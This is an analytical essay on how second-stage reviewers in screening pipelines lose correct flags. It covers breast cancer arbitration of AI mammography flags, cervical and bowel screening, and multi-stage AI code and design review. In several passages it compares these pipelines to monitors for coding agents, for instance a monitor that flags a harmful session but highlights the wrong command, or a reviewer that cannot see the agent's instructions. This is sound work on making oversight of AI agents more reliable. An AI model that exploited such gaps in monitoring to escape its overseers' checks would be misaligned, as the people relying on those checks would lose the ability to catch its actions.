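The researchers compared two arrangements on the same women. The human arm used the original decisions of both readers, while the AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with the AI. Then 22 specialists, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms under each centre's usual rules. For cases in the AI arm, they saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, the first reader's notes, and any mammograms from the previous screening.

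Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 65.4% of the cancers, compared with 55.7% for the two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%. Both are low because about half of the 723 cancers were ones that the programme had not found at that screening. The percentages correspond to these numbers of women:

| Type of cancer | Total | Flagged by two humans | Recalled after arbitration | Flagged by human or AI | Recalled after arbitration |
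|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The AI's advantage was entirely in cancers that the programme had originally missed. The AI arm flagged 32.4% of interval cancers and 34.0% of next-round cancers, while the two human readers flagged 15.4% and 12.8%. After arbitration, these rates fell to 8.8% and 8.1% for the AI arm and 5.9% and 5.5% for the human readers. Overall, the AI arm's lead fell from 70 cancers to 9.

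This is a lost gain rather than a worse system. The AI arm finished 1.2 percentage points ahead (95% confidence interval from 0.7 points behind to 3.2 points ahead), so the data are compatible with a very small loss but not a large one. The arbitrators also removed the AI's extra false alarms. Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 11.8% of women without cancer and the human arm flagged 8.7%. After arbitration, the rates were 3.2% and 3.5%.

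The AI arm did save labour. The number of arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, but the number of ordinary readings halved. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, total reading time fell by 40%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every recall.

### Why arbitrators dismissed correct flags

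The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, the programme found 13 at that screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked it correctly. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue inside a misplaced box was right about the box, even though the woman had cancer or would soon develop it.

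In another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer, so these were plainly missed opportunities. In 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere. The remaining 4 women each had more than one cancer, one of which the AI had marked correctly.

On its own, the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but it marked the right place in only 16% and 15%. Its catch rate on these difficult cancers therefore overstated how much it could help a reviewer. A monitor for coding agents could have the same weakness. If it flags a harmful session but highlights a harmless command, the flag counts towards its catch rate but sends the reviewer to the wrong place.

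Misleading boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing too. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 wrongly placed boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The AI also had less information than the arbitrators, because it did not analyse earlier mammograms. A suspicious spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the overruled women, compared with about half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. The AI did not show confidence scores, which might have helped the arbitrators decide which boxes to take seriously. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, the second-lowest of five answers.

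These explanations are plausible, but Warren and colleagues did not test them by changing what the arbitrators saw. The researchers suggest that the AI should use earlier mammograms, draw fewer false boxes and show how confident it is in each box. They also raise the possibility of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. This would prevent arbitrators from wrongly dismissing those flags, but also from catching the AI's confident mistakes.

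Arbitrators dismiss correct flags from humans as well. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Of 911 interval cancers, 117 were in women whom at least one radiologist had flagged but the consensus discussion had cleared. So were 277 of the 2,016 cancers found at the next screening round.

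The arbitrators in London seem to have been stricter about flags in the AI arm. They upheld 41% (21 of 51) of the interval and next-round cancers that the two humans had flagged, but 25% (31 of 124) of those flagged in the AI arm. This doesn't prove a bias against the AI, because the additional cancers may have been harder to see and many of the boxes were in the wrong place.

A dismissed flag still carries some information. In Norway, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women whose flags were dismissed as for women whom neither radiologist had flagged, after adjustment for age and whether it was their first screening. Martiniussen and colleagues conclude that more personalised follow-up might help. In pipeline terms, the programme could give dismissed cases a safer route than unflagged cases, instead of treating the two alike.

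### How the assumed arbitrator changes the answer

Having specialists arbitrate thousands of cases is expensive, so many studies simulate arbitration or leave it out. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same version of Google's AI on 115,973 women from five UK screening services, two of which appear to be the centres in the arbitration study. They estimated that using the AI as the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. But this estimate leaves out arbitration, so it may include cancers that an arbitrator would have dismissed.

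The arbitration study had almost the same result before arbitration, with the AI arm flagging 17% more cancers than the human arm, but after arbitration the AI arm had recalled under 3% more. Kelly and colleagues say they could only model how many cancers would go forward to arbitration and assessment, and they refer readers to the arbitration study for the effect on radiologists' decisions. A reader who took the 17.7% as a forecast of extra diagnoses would still greatly overestimate them.

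Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, used 275,900 mammograms from the UK and Hungary and a different AI, made by Kheiron. They made nearly the opposite assumption. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, the simulation reused the original arbitrators' decision, or the second reader's if there had been no arbitration.

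Suppose the AI correctly flags a cancer that both original readers missed. There was no arbitration at the time, so the simulation uses the second reader's "no recall" and dismisses the flag. The AI can therefore never add such a cancer, even if it would be obvious to an arbitrator who knew where to look. Of the 111 interval cancers that the AI flagged, only 27 led to a recall in the simulation. The share of all known cancers recalled fell from 86.1% to 83.9% in the UK and from 88.8% to 87.5% in Hungary, although both results met the researchers' standard for being no worse than two humans.

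Sharma and colleagues expected real arbitrators to do better than this and described their results as a likely lower bound. That is reasonable but not certain, because the simulation assumes that arbitrators would again uphold every cancer they upheld the first time. In London, the new arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the programme had originally found, even in the human arm. The pessimistic rule for new flags was also fairly realistic. It upheld 24% of the interval cancers that Kheiron's AI flagged, and the specialists in London upheld roughly the same share of those that Google's AI flagged.

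A compromise is to simulate an arbitrator with the average accuracy of the real ones. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) did this with 249,402 Danish mammograms in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*. They criticised reusing second readers' decisions because it makes the AI arrangement look too similar to the original one. In their simulation, replacing the first reader with an AI left cancer detection about the same, at 6.09 per 1,000 mammograms instead of 6.03. Replacing the second reader with the same AI at the same threshold reduced it to 5.91, because the second readers in Denmark were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers.

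Average accuracy can still mislead if the AI's additional flags are harder to judge than the old ones. The counts from London show how much this matters. The table applies different assumptions about arbitration to the same flags:

| Assumption about arbitration | Cancers recalled, two humans | Cancers recalled, human and AI | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag leads to a recall | 403 | 473 | 70 |
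| Arbitrators uphold 86% of true flags in both arms | 347 | 407 | 60 |
| Arbitrators uphold the same share of each type of cancer in both arms | 347 | 375 | 28 |
| Actual decisions | 347 | 356 | 9 |

The 86% in the second row is the average share of true flags that arbitrators upheld in the human arm. Applying that average to the AI arm preserves most of the AI's advantage. But the AI's extra flags were on interval and next-round cancers, which arbitrators usually dismissed even when a human had flagged them. Allowing for this cuts the advantage to 28 cancers. The last 19 cancers are lost from the advantage because arbitrators upheld a smaller share of these difficult cancers in the AI arm than in the human arm.

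*Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024) examined how good the arbitrators would have to be, using 108,970 mammograms from Western Australia. On 20,120 of these, the AI and a radiologist disagreed and no real arbitration had taken place. The screening programme had found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, and the AI arrangement would have found 7.30 with perfect arbitration.

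The simulations varied the share of cancers that arbitrators recalled. If arbitrators recalled every cancer the programme had originally found, the AI arrangement was more than 95% likely to beat the programme only if they also recalled at least 63% of the interval cancers. If they recalled only 80% of the cancers originally found, that threshold rose to 91%. In London, arbitration in the AI arm led to the recall of 12 of the 44 flagged interval cancers, or 27%. The Australian thresholds apply to a different programme and AI, but they make it less surprising that so little of the gain remained.

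### When the AI reads first

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Strasbourg, looked more closely at how the source of a flag affects the person judging it. It used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each acted as first reader and marked suspicious areas with boxes. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers. They could accept or dismiss the boxes or add their own, and their decision was final.

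For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether a case came with the AI's boxes or a radiologist's. They also randomly chose whether to reveal which it was. All the boxes looked alike, so the reader could not easily guess. The table gives the results by breast:

| | Radiologist first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's catch rate | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| First reader's false-alarm rate | 15.5% | 28.5% |
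| Cancers recalled in the final decision | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| False alarms in the final decision | 16.4% | 20.5% |

The final result was worse on both measures when the AI read first. More cancers were missed, even though the AI and the radiologists had almost the same catch rate at the start. The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI, which is enough to explain the whole gap in missed cancers. The AI read first in about half of the 368 second readings of a breast with cancer, so if the second readers had upheld all 13 flags, the final catch rate with the AI first would have risen by about seven percentage points, to roughly 92%.

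Distrust of AI probably does not fully explain the dismissals, since seven happened when the reader knew that the AI had drawn the box and six when the reader did not. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that too many false boxes or badly sized ones may also have contributed. Thirteen cases are too few to separate these causes.

The second readers were better at correcting the AI's false alarms. After the researchers accounted for whether the first reader had been right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI. But some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. The readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

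Readers also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew who had drawn the boxes (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%). They had all received a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes before the experiment, so when they knew the source, they knew which kinds of error to expect.

The researchers in this study set the AI's threshold so that it would catch about as many cancers as the average radiologist. At that setting it raised nearly twice as many false alarms, which makes it the worse monitor, so the study doesn't show that a better monitor led to a worse result. Testing a better monitor would require an AI that caught more cancers at the radiologists' false-alarm rate, or the same number with fewer false alarms. The Strasbourg results do show that two monitors with the same catch rate can lead to different numbers of missed cancers after review.

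The default route in Strasbourg was also much stronger than in London, because a second reader examined every mammogram, with or without boxes. On 20 occasions, the second reader found a cancer that the first had missed. But the readers had no earlier mammograms, and 39% of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to a prevalence of 0.6%, which gave 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the AI first and 168 with a radiologist first, compared with about 42 in London's human arm. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases but does not account for how the same readers would behave if cancer were rare.

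### What past mammograms cannot settle

All these studies applied new procedures to old cases, so the effect of workload remains largely untested. In London, each pair of arbitrators reviewed batches of ten cases that mixed the two arms. If the AI's additional false alarms made them tired or sceptical, this would have affected their judgement of both arms, so comparing the arms would not reveal it. In real use, arbitrators at one of the centres would face more than twice as many cases as before. The finding that the system did not get worse is therefore weak evidence that more flags won't harm the review of cases the old monitor already caught.

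The first readers in London also made their decisions before the AI was involved, so the study could not show whether they would relax if they knew an accurate AI would check the same mammogram, or take more care if they knew no second human would. It could not show how arbitrators would change with experience either. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, and readers who learned over several years which of the AI's flags had been correct might uphold more of them, or fewer.

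Old records also leave the outcomes uncertain. If only the AI flagged a woman, she had no further tests at the time. If she was later diagnosed with cancer, the study counts the flag as correct, but doctors might have found nothing if they had recalled her, especially if the AI had marked the wrong place. An AI might also correctly flag a slow-growing cancer that nobody diagnoses during the follow-up period, and the study would count the flag as a false alarm. None of the studies can show whether finding the additional cancers earlier would have improved anyone's health.

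The choice of comparison can favour the humans too. A cancer counts as found at screening only if the original decisions led to its discovery, so a study that reuses those decisions credits the humans with finding all of these cancers by definition. Warren and colleagues avoided this by having the new arbitrators judge both arms, and the human arm then missed 7% of the cancers originally found at screening.

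A threshold chosen on old images may also work differently on new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024 without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the thresholds with data from 2016, and both the X-ray machines and the readers' habits had since changed.

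The researchers had aimed to keep the rate at which the AI flagged women within two percentage points of the first reader's, and the number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual level. After they raised the threshold, the AI flagged 6.7% of women at one service, which met the first target, but 10% at the other, more than twice the human rate of 4.7%. Arbitrators there would have received many more flags than expected from the old mammograms, and only a trial in which the flags affected real care could show how arbitrators would cope.

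## Screening trials and programme records

In a trial or a working programme, the AI's flags affect which women return for more tests, so researchers can count the cancers the whole pipeline finds. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial that compared two complete pipelines on similar groups of women.

### A randomised comparison of two pipelines

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening supported by an AI called Transpara. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the mammogram before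 switching on the AI's marks, which showed suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

A high score therefore kept the usual two readers and added the AI's marks, while a lower score removed one reader. The trial deliberately weakened the default route, and in return radiologists had far less to read. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later reported the trial's main outcome, which was the rate of interval cancers. The table combines the two sets of results:

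| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Arbitrations | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost no change in false alarms. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the confidence interval ranges from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial's standard for "no worse" allowed an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met it. A large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, but the trial did not establish a decrease.

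Gommers and colleagues also found that the programme's overall catch rate rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. This figure should be read cautiously because it counts a cancer as missed only if it appeared before the next screening. The reported rates imply about 82 such interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, its 76 extra detections would have raised the catch rate to about 78%. Some of those 76 cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. But most were small invasive cancers, which suggests that many of the detections were useful.

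The trial changed several things together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would look harder at a mammogram if they knew that cancer was relatively common among those with the same score. This would use the low-prevalence effect to the programme's advantage. The radiologists may also have improved with practice. Detection was only 20% higher among the first 80,000 women in the trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists came to trust the AI more as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled. Chance could also explain the lower early figure.

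### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study tested a different design in ordinary practice, following 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). Two radiologists read every mammogram and could choose whether to use the AI software. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could keep or change the decision.

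After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI software for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious mammograms in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and tested the correction in several ways, but the result is still less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

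Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that the programme would have missed these cancers without the alerts, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have flagged some of them. The outcomes for the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected are unknown.

This design makes it hard for an alert to cause direct harm. The radiologist has already cleared the woman when the alert appears, so rejecting a correct alert does not change that decision. The "normal" tag is riskier because it could make radiologists less careful. They spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 67 seconds on the others, although the tagged ones were probably easier to read.

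The study's counts allow a rough estimate of how many cancers radiologists might have missed because of the tag. Radiologists who used the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the AI considered normal. Those who did not use it found 25 among 107,164. At the second rate, the first group would have found about 36. The tag may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the alerts helped them find up to 204 more. The numbers are small and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the software, so the 16 could be an artefact. But the estimate illustrates how a pipeline can improve overall even if the default route gets slightly worse.

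More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Their rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while that of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Detection clearly improved, but we can only tell how much the women benefited from later data on interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round.

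### Adding the AI or replacing a radiologist

In two studies, two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms without seeing one another's results, and any woman flagged by at least one of them went to arbitration. This let the researchers compare adding the AI as a third reader with using it in place of one radiologist.

The larger study, ScreenTrustCAD, took place at a hospital in Stockholm. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report the results for 55,581 women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did the same with 15,356 women at a German screening unit:

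| Readers | Sent to arbitration | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm: two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| Stockholm: one radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Stockholm: two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| Germany: two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| Germany: one radiologist and AI | 1,848 | 704 | 110 or 111 |
| Germany: two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

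The German study has two figures for replacement because Lehnen and colleagues averaged over different radiologists, and their analyses rounded the result differently.

In both places, screening found the most cancers when the AI was added and both radiologists stayed, as expected when any reader can send a woman to arbitration. When the AI replaced the second radiologist in Stockholm, it found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, but 8 others were missed, for a net gain of 11. In Germany, the AI found 10 such cancers and 4 or 5 others were missed, a net gain small enough to be due to chance.

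The choice between the two arrangements depends on what else the radiologists could do with their time. In Stockholm, bringing back the second radiologist to read alongside the AI and the first finds 8 more cancers. It also requires another reading of every mammogram and leads to about 1,000 more arbitrations and 160 more recalls.

The cancers that AI misses could be more dangerous than the extra ones it finds. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist had flagged, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A total count of detected cancers would not show this difference. However, the numbers are very small, and MASAI showed no sign of the problem. Radiologists there found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and 6 without, even though most mammograms in the AI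 group were read by only one radiologist.

Replacing a radiologist with AI increased detection by about 4% in Stockholm and 5% in Germany, similar to the gain of under 3% that Warren and colleagues found in London. The gains in MASAI and PRAIM were much larger. Lehnen and colleagues used almost the same version of Transpara as MASAI, yet adding it to two radiologists raised detection by 9.5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. One possible reason is that radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM received the AI's information while still reading the mammogram, whereas in the other studies the AI's flags went to arbitrators who knew a colleague had seen nothing wrong. But the programmes also differed in many other ways, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the true gains could be closer together.

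Arbitration also determines how many healthy women are recalled when the first stage is more sensitive. Replacing a radiologist with AI in Stockholm sent 21% more women to arbitration, but the arbitrators recalled 4% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found no consistent effect on recalls across six studies. Recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to the threshold and the handling of disagreements, not to the AI itself.

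### How often arbitrators upheld the AI's flags

In Stockholm, arbitrators considered 1,898 women whom only the AI had flagged. They recalled 87 of them, or 4.6%, and 19 had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis that compares these women with others who went to arbitration. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it:

| Flagged by | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
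|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 283 |

The arbitrators were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses per woman flagged. This suggests that the arbitrators gave too little weight to the AI's flags or too much to the radiologists'.

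A high cancer rate among the people recalled does not prove that arbitrators dismissed many cancers. Arbitrators who recall only the most convincing 5% of a group will find cancer in a large share of those they recall, even if the other 95% are healthy. The researchers note that the AI's flags may have involved signs that were less obvious to a radiologist, in which case the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust.

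In the German study, subtracting the results for two radiologists from those for all three readers leaves 861 women whom only the AI flagged. Arbitrators recalled 149 of these, or 17%, nearly four times the share in Stockholm. They found 10 cancers, or about 12 per 1,000 women flagged, compared with 10 per 1,000 in Stockholm. The two groups were not quite alike, since the programmes used different AIs and cancer was more common in Germany. If they had been alike, these figures would mean that the Stockholm arbitrators missed very few cancers by being stricter.

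When only the AI had flagged a woman in the Stockholm study, arbitrators knew that two radiologists had already cleared her. If the AI had replaced a radiologist, only one would have done so. Dembrower and colleagues think this made arbitrators more likely to dismiss the flag, so the study may underestimate what replacement would achieve. The study also cannot compare interval cancers with and without replacement, because every woman had all three readings.

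Radiologists who are told to trust an AI still reject some of its flags. In MASAI, the AI marked about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues regard this as evidence that radiologists protect women from unnecessary tests. Some of the women who were not recalled may have had cancer, but the pipeline still found many more cancers than double reading did. So a pipeline can work well even when the reviewer rejects most of the monitor's strongest warnings.

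### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Martiniussen and colleagues counted 697 cancers that the Norwegian programme found after arbitrators upheld a flag from only one of the two radiologists. Another 340 women had a single flag that arbitrators dismissed, and were then diagnosed with cancer before or at the next screening. By this count, arbitrators upheld about two-thirds of the single flags on women with cancer. The true share may be higher, because some of the dismissed flags may have been for something other than the later cancer.

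The cancers that appeared between screenings were no milder in women whom a radiologist had flagged, so the early warning had no apparent benefit for them. The median size was 20 millimetres after a dismissed flag and 19 when neither radiologist had flagged anything, and the cancers had reached the lymph nodes in 42% and 40% of cases respectively.

Recalling every flagged woman would lead to many unnecessary recalls. Arbitrators cleared 30,242 women, and the records link 394 of them, or about one in 77, to a later cancer. Among the women they recalled, about one in seven had cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest a less burdensome option, screening cleared women again after one year instead of two, but this would still increase radiologists' workload and produce more false alarms.

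A correct flag can also fail after arbitrators uphold it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Arbitrators had discussed 31 of these cases at the earlier screening. They dismissed 15 and sent 16 women for further tests, which did not find the cancer. Radiologists who later reviewed the mammograms judged that 15 of those 16 had shown signs worth investigating. A developer who measures only whether reviewers uphold flags would count all 16 as successes.

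Both sets of records show lost gains, but they don't show that the system got worse. In Norway, nearly all of the dismissed women would also have gone home if nobody had flagged them.

### A weak second stage in cervical screening

Cervical screening can include the kind of early repeat that Martiniussen and colleagues propose. Many programmes start with a test for HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers. If the test is positive, a laboratory examines cells from the cervix under a microscope (cytology). Women with abnormal cells then have a closer examination. The HPV test is more sensitive than cytology, so the pipeline has a good monitor and a weaker reviewer.

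Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 women have a serious precancerous change, that the HPV test detects 95% of these changes and that cytology detects 70%. A programme that uses cytology alone finds 70 of the women. If it switches to HPV testing followed by cytology, and the two tests err independently, it finds only about 67 (100 × 0.95 × 0.7) at the first visit. The programme initially finds fewer cases, even though its new first test is much more sensitive, because cytology must now confirm each positive HPV result.

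The result depends on what happens to the 28 or 29 women with a positive HPV test and apparently normal cells. If the programme treats them like women with a negative test, the switch has made detection worse. Suppose instead that it invites them for another HPV test after a year and sends those who are still positive directly for the closer examination. If this finds 80% of the 28 or 29, the total rises to about 89. The programme would need to find only about one in eight of them to match cytology alone.

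A one-year delay is usually acceptable because precancerous changes tend to take years to become cancer. It also spares many healthy women an examination, since most HPV infections clear without treatment. The same arrangement would be much less useful for a monitor of AI agents if a dismissed action took effect immediately.

### A scarce second stage in bowel screening

Bowel screening has a different weakness, which is that it depends on follow-up colonoscopies. A common test measures traces of blood in a stool sample, and people whose result is above a chosen threshold have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Colonoscopy is accurate but requires trained staff and equipment, so lowering the threshold finds more cancers only if enough colonoscopies are available.

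Suppose, again with invented figures, that a programme tests 20,000 people a month, of whom 100 have cancer, and can perform 600 colonoscopies a month. With a high threshold, the test flags 600 people (3%), including 70 of those with cancer, and the programme can examine them all. With a low threshold, the test flags 85 of those with cancer, but it flags 1,200 people (6%) in total, twice as many as the programme can examine.

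One response is to test only 10,000 people a month at the low threshold and examine all 600 who are flagged. The programme would then find 85% of 50 cancers, or about 43, instead of 70. The catch rate among the people tested would rise, but total detection would fall by almost 40%, because each colonoscopy would be less likely to find a cancer. A programme that could perform 1,200 colonoscopies a month would instead find 15 more cancers by lowering the threshold.

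The other response is to keep testing everyone and let people wait. The queue then grows by 600 people a month, which lengthens the wait by a month every month. The lower threshold helps the 15 additional people with cancer, who might otherwise have waited two years for their next test. But it delays diagnosis for the 70 whom the programme used to examine promptly.

If every month of delay is equally harmful, the two effects balance when 15 × 24 = 85 × w, where w is the waiting time in months. The lower threshold therefore does more harm than good if the wait is longer than just over four months. This break-even point would shift if cancers became harder to treat after a particular point, or if symptoms led some of the 15 people to a doctor sooner. Examining the people with the most blood in their samples first would avoid most of the harm.

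## Tests of AI reviewers working in sequence

Reviewing models are cheap enough to run on every flag, so they rarely create queues like those in bowel screening. But they can dismiss correct flags. Researchers test for this by planting known errors in documents, passing the documents through several AI stages and checking which errors reach the final report.

### Five review stages against one reviewer

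Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model is a method for designing software with AI. One AI session, the "elephant", drafts a design in a long conversation with a developer. Sessions that have not seen the conversation, the "goldfish", then review the draft in five stages. One stage restates the design, and another checks it for technical faults. A final step merges the findings into a single prioritised report.

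Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents, or 423 in total. The five-stage review was then compared with a single fresh session of the same model:

| Review | Planted defects found | Average minutes per document |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50.4% | 1.9 |
| Three separate reviewers, findings pooled | 54.4% | 5.8 |
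| Five stages, final report only | 44.9% | 9.4 |
| Five stages, final and intermediate reports pooled | 52.0% | 9.4 |

A third of the defects contradicted something stated only in the conversation, and both the single reviewer and the five-stage review missed nearly all of these. Of the remaining defects, the single reviewer found 75% and the five-stage review found 67%.

The last row of the table suggests that the merging step discarded correct findings, because the pooled reports received credit for 30 more defects than the final report alone. But a longer list gives the judging models more chances to see a match that isn't there. Farrag measured this by asking them to look for sham defects, which nobody had planted. They wrongly credited the final reports with 11 of 282 shams and the pooled reports with 24.

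Farrag corrects the main results for such errors with the formula

corrected share = (p − f) / (s − f)

where p is the share of real defects credited, f is the share of shams credited and s is the share of known matches that the judges recognised, about 99%. Applying it to the overall totals gives about 43% for the final reports and 48% for the pooled ones. By this rough estimate, the merging step lost about 20 real defects. The corrected figure for one reviewer is about 50%, so the five stages would probably not have beaten a single reviewer even if the merging step had kept everything.

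Farrag cites software engineering experiments from the 1990s that showed the same trade-off. Meetings between human inspectors could discard real findings, but pooling the inspectors' separate lists could raise more false alarms. Pooling has a drawback with AI reviewers too, because three separate reviewers produced about 69 findings per document, compared with about 21 in the five-stage report.

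The size of the five-stage review's disadvantage is uncertain. The five-stage review did slightly better than one reviewer on the first 12 documents and clearly worse on the other 35. An earlier version of the judging instructions gave a smaller gap that could be due to chance. The five stages also found 11 defects that all three separate reviewers missed, although those reviewers found 51 that the five stages missed. The safest conclusion is that the extra stages made the review take about five times as long without measurably improving it.

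Giving the reviewer more information made a much larger difference. A single reviewer that could also read the drafting conversation found 95% of the decisions that the design had left out, compared with 62% without the conversation, and 98% of the contradictions, compared with almost none. Similarly, a model that checks whether a coding agent has exceeded its instructions would need to see those instructions, and adding reviewers that lacked them would not help much.

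### What a deletion pass removes

Many code-review tools end with a stage that deletes doubtful findings, to spare programmers false alarms. Suppose a tool reports 20 problems, of which 14 are real, and its final stage deletes 8 findings, including 4 real problems. The share of findings that are correct rises from 70% to 83%, so the tool seems to have improved, but it now reports only 10 real problems, down from 14. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, argues that a tool's accuracy means little unless its developer also records what the tool deleted.

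Kwon tested a pipeline on eight code files, each with one planted defect, and ran each version of the pipeline three times per file. Two AI reviewers from different model families first listed the problems they saw. In two of the versions, they then revised their lists, and could add, correct or drop findings. Finally, each checked the other's findings. The table shows how many times, out of 24, the pipeline had found the planted defect at each point:

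| Version | After first round | After revision | After final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 14 | – | 14 |
| Revision after seeing the other reviewer's list | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Revision without seeing the other list | 20 | 22 | 22 |

Neither later stage lost a planted defect that an earlier one had found. One reason may be that this pipeline reopens and audits its deletions before it marks a run as complete. The final check also deleted only 8 of 498 findings across the three versions. A separate scoring model had judged all but 4 of the 498 to be real problems, so at least 4 of the 8 deleted findings were apparently real problems, though not planted defects.

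This evidence is too limited to show that later stages are safe. The first rounds of the two versions with revision produced 35 detections that the revision could have lost, and it lost none. Even if the detections were independent, that result would be compatible with a true loss rate as high as about 8%. They came from repeated runs on the same few files, so they were not independent, and the true rate could be higher still.

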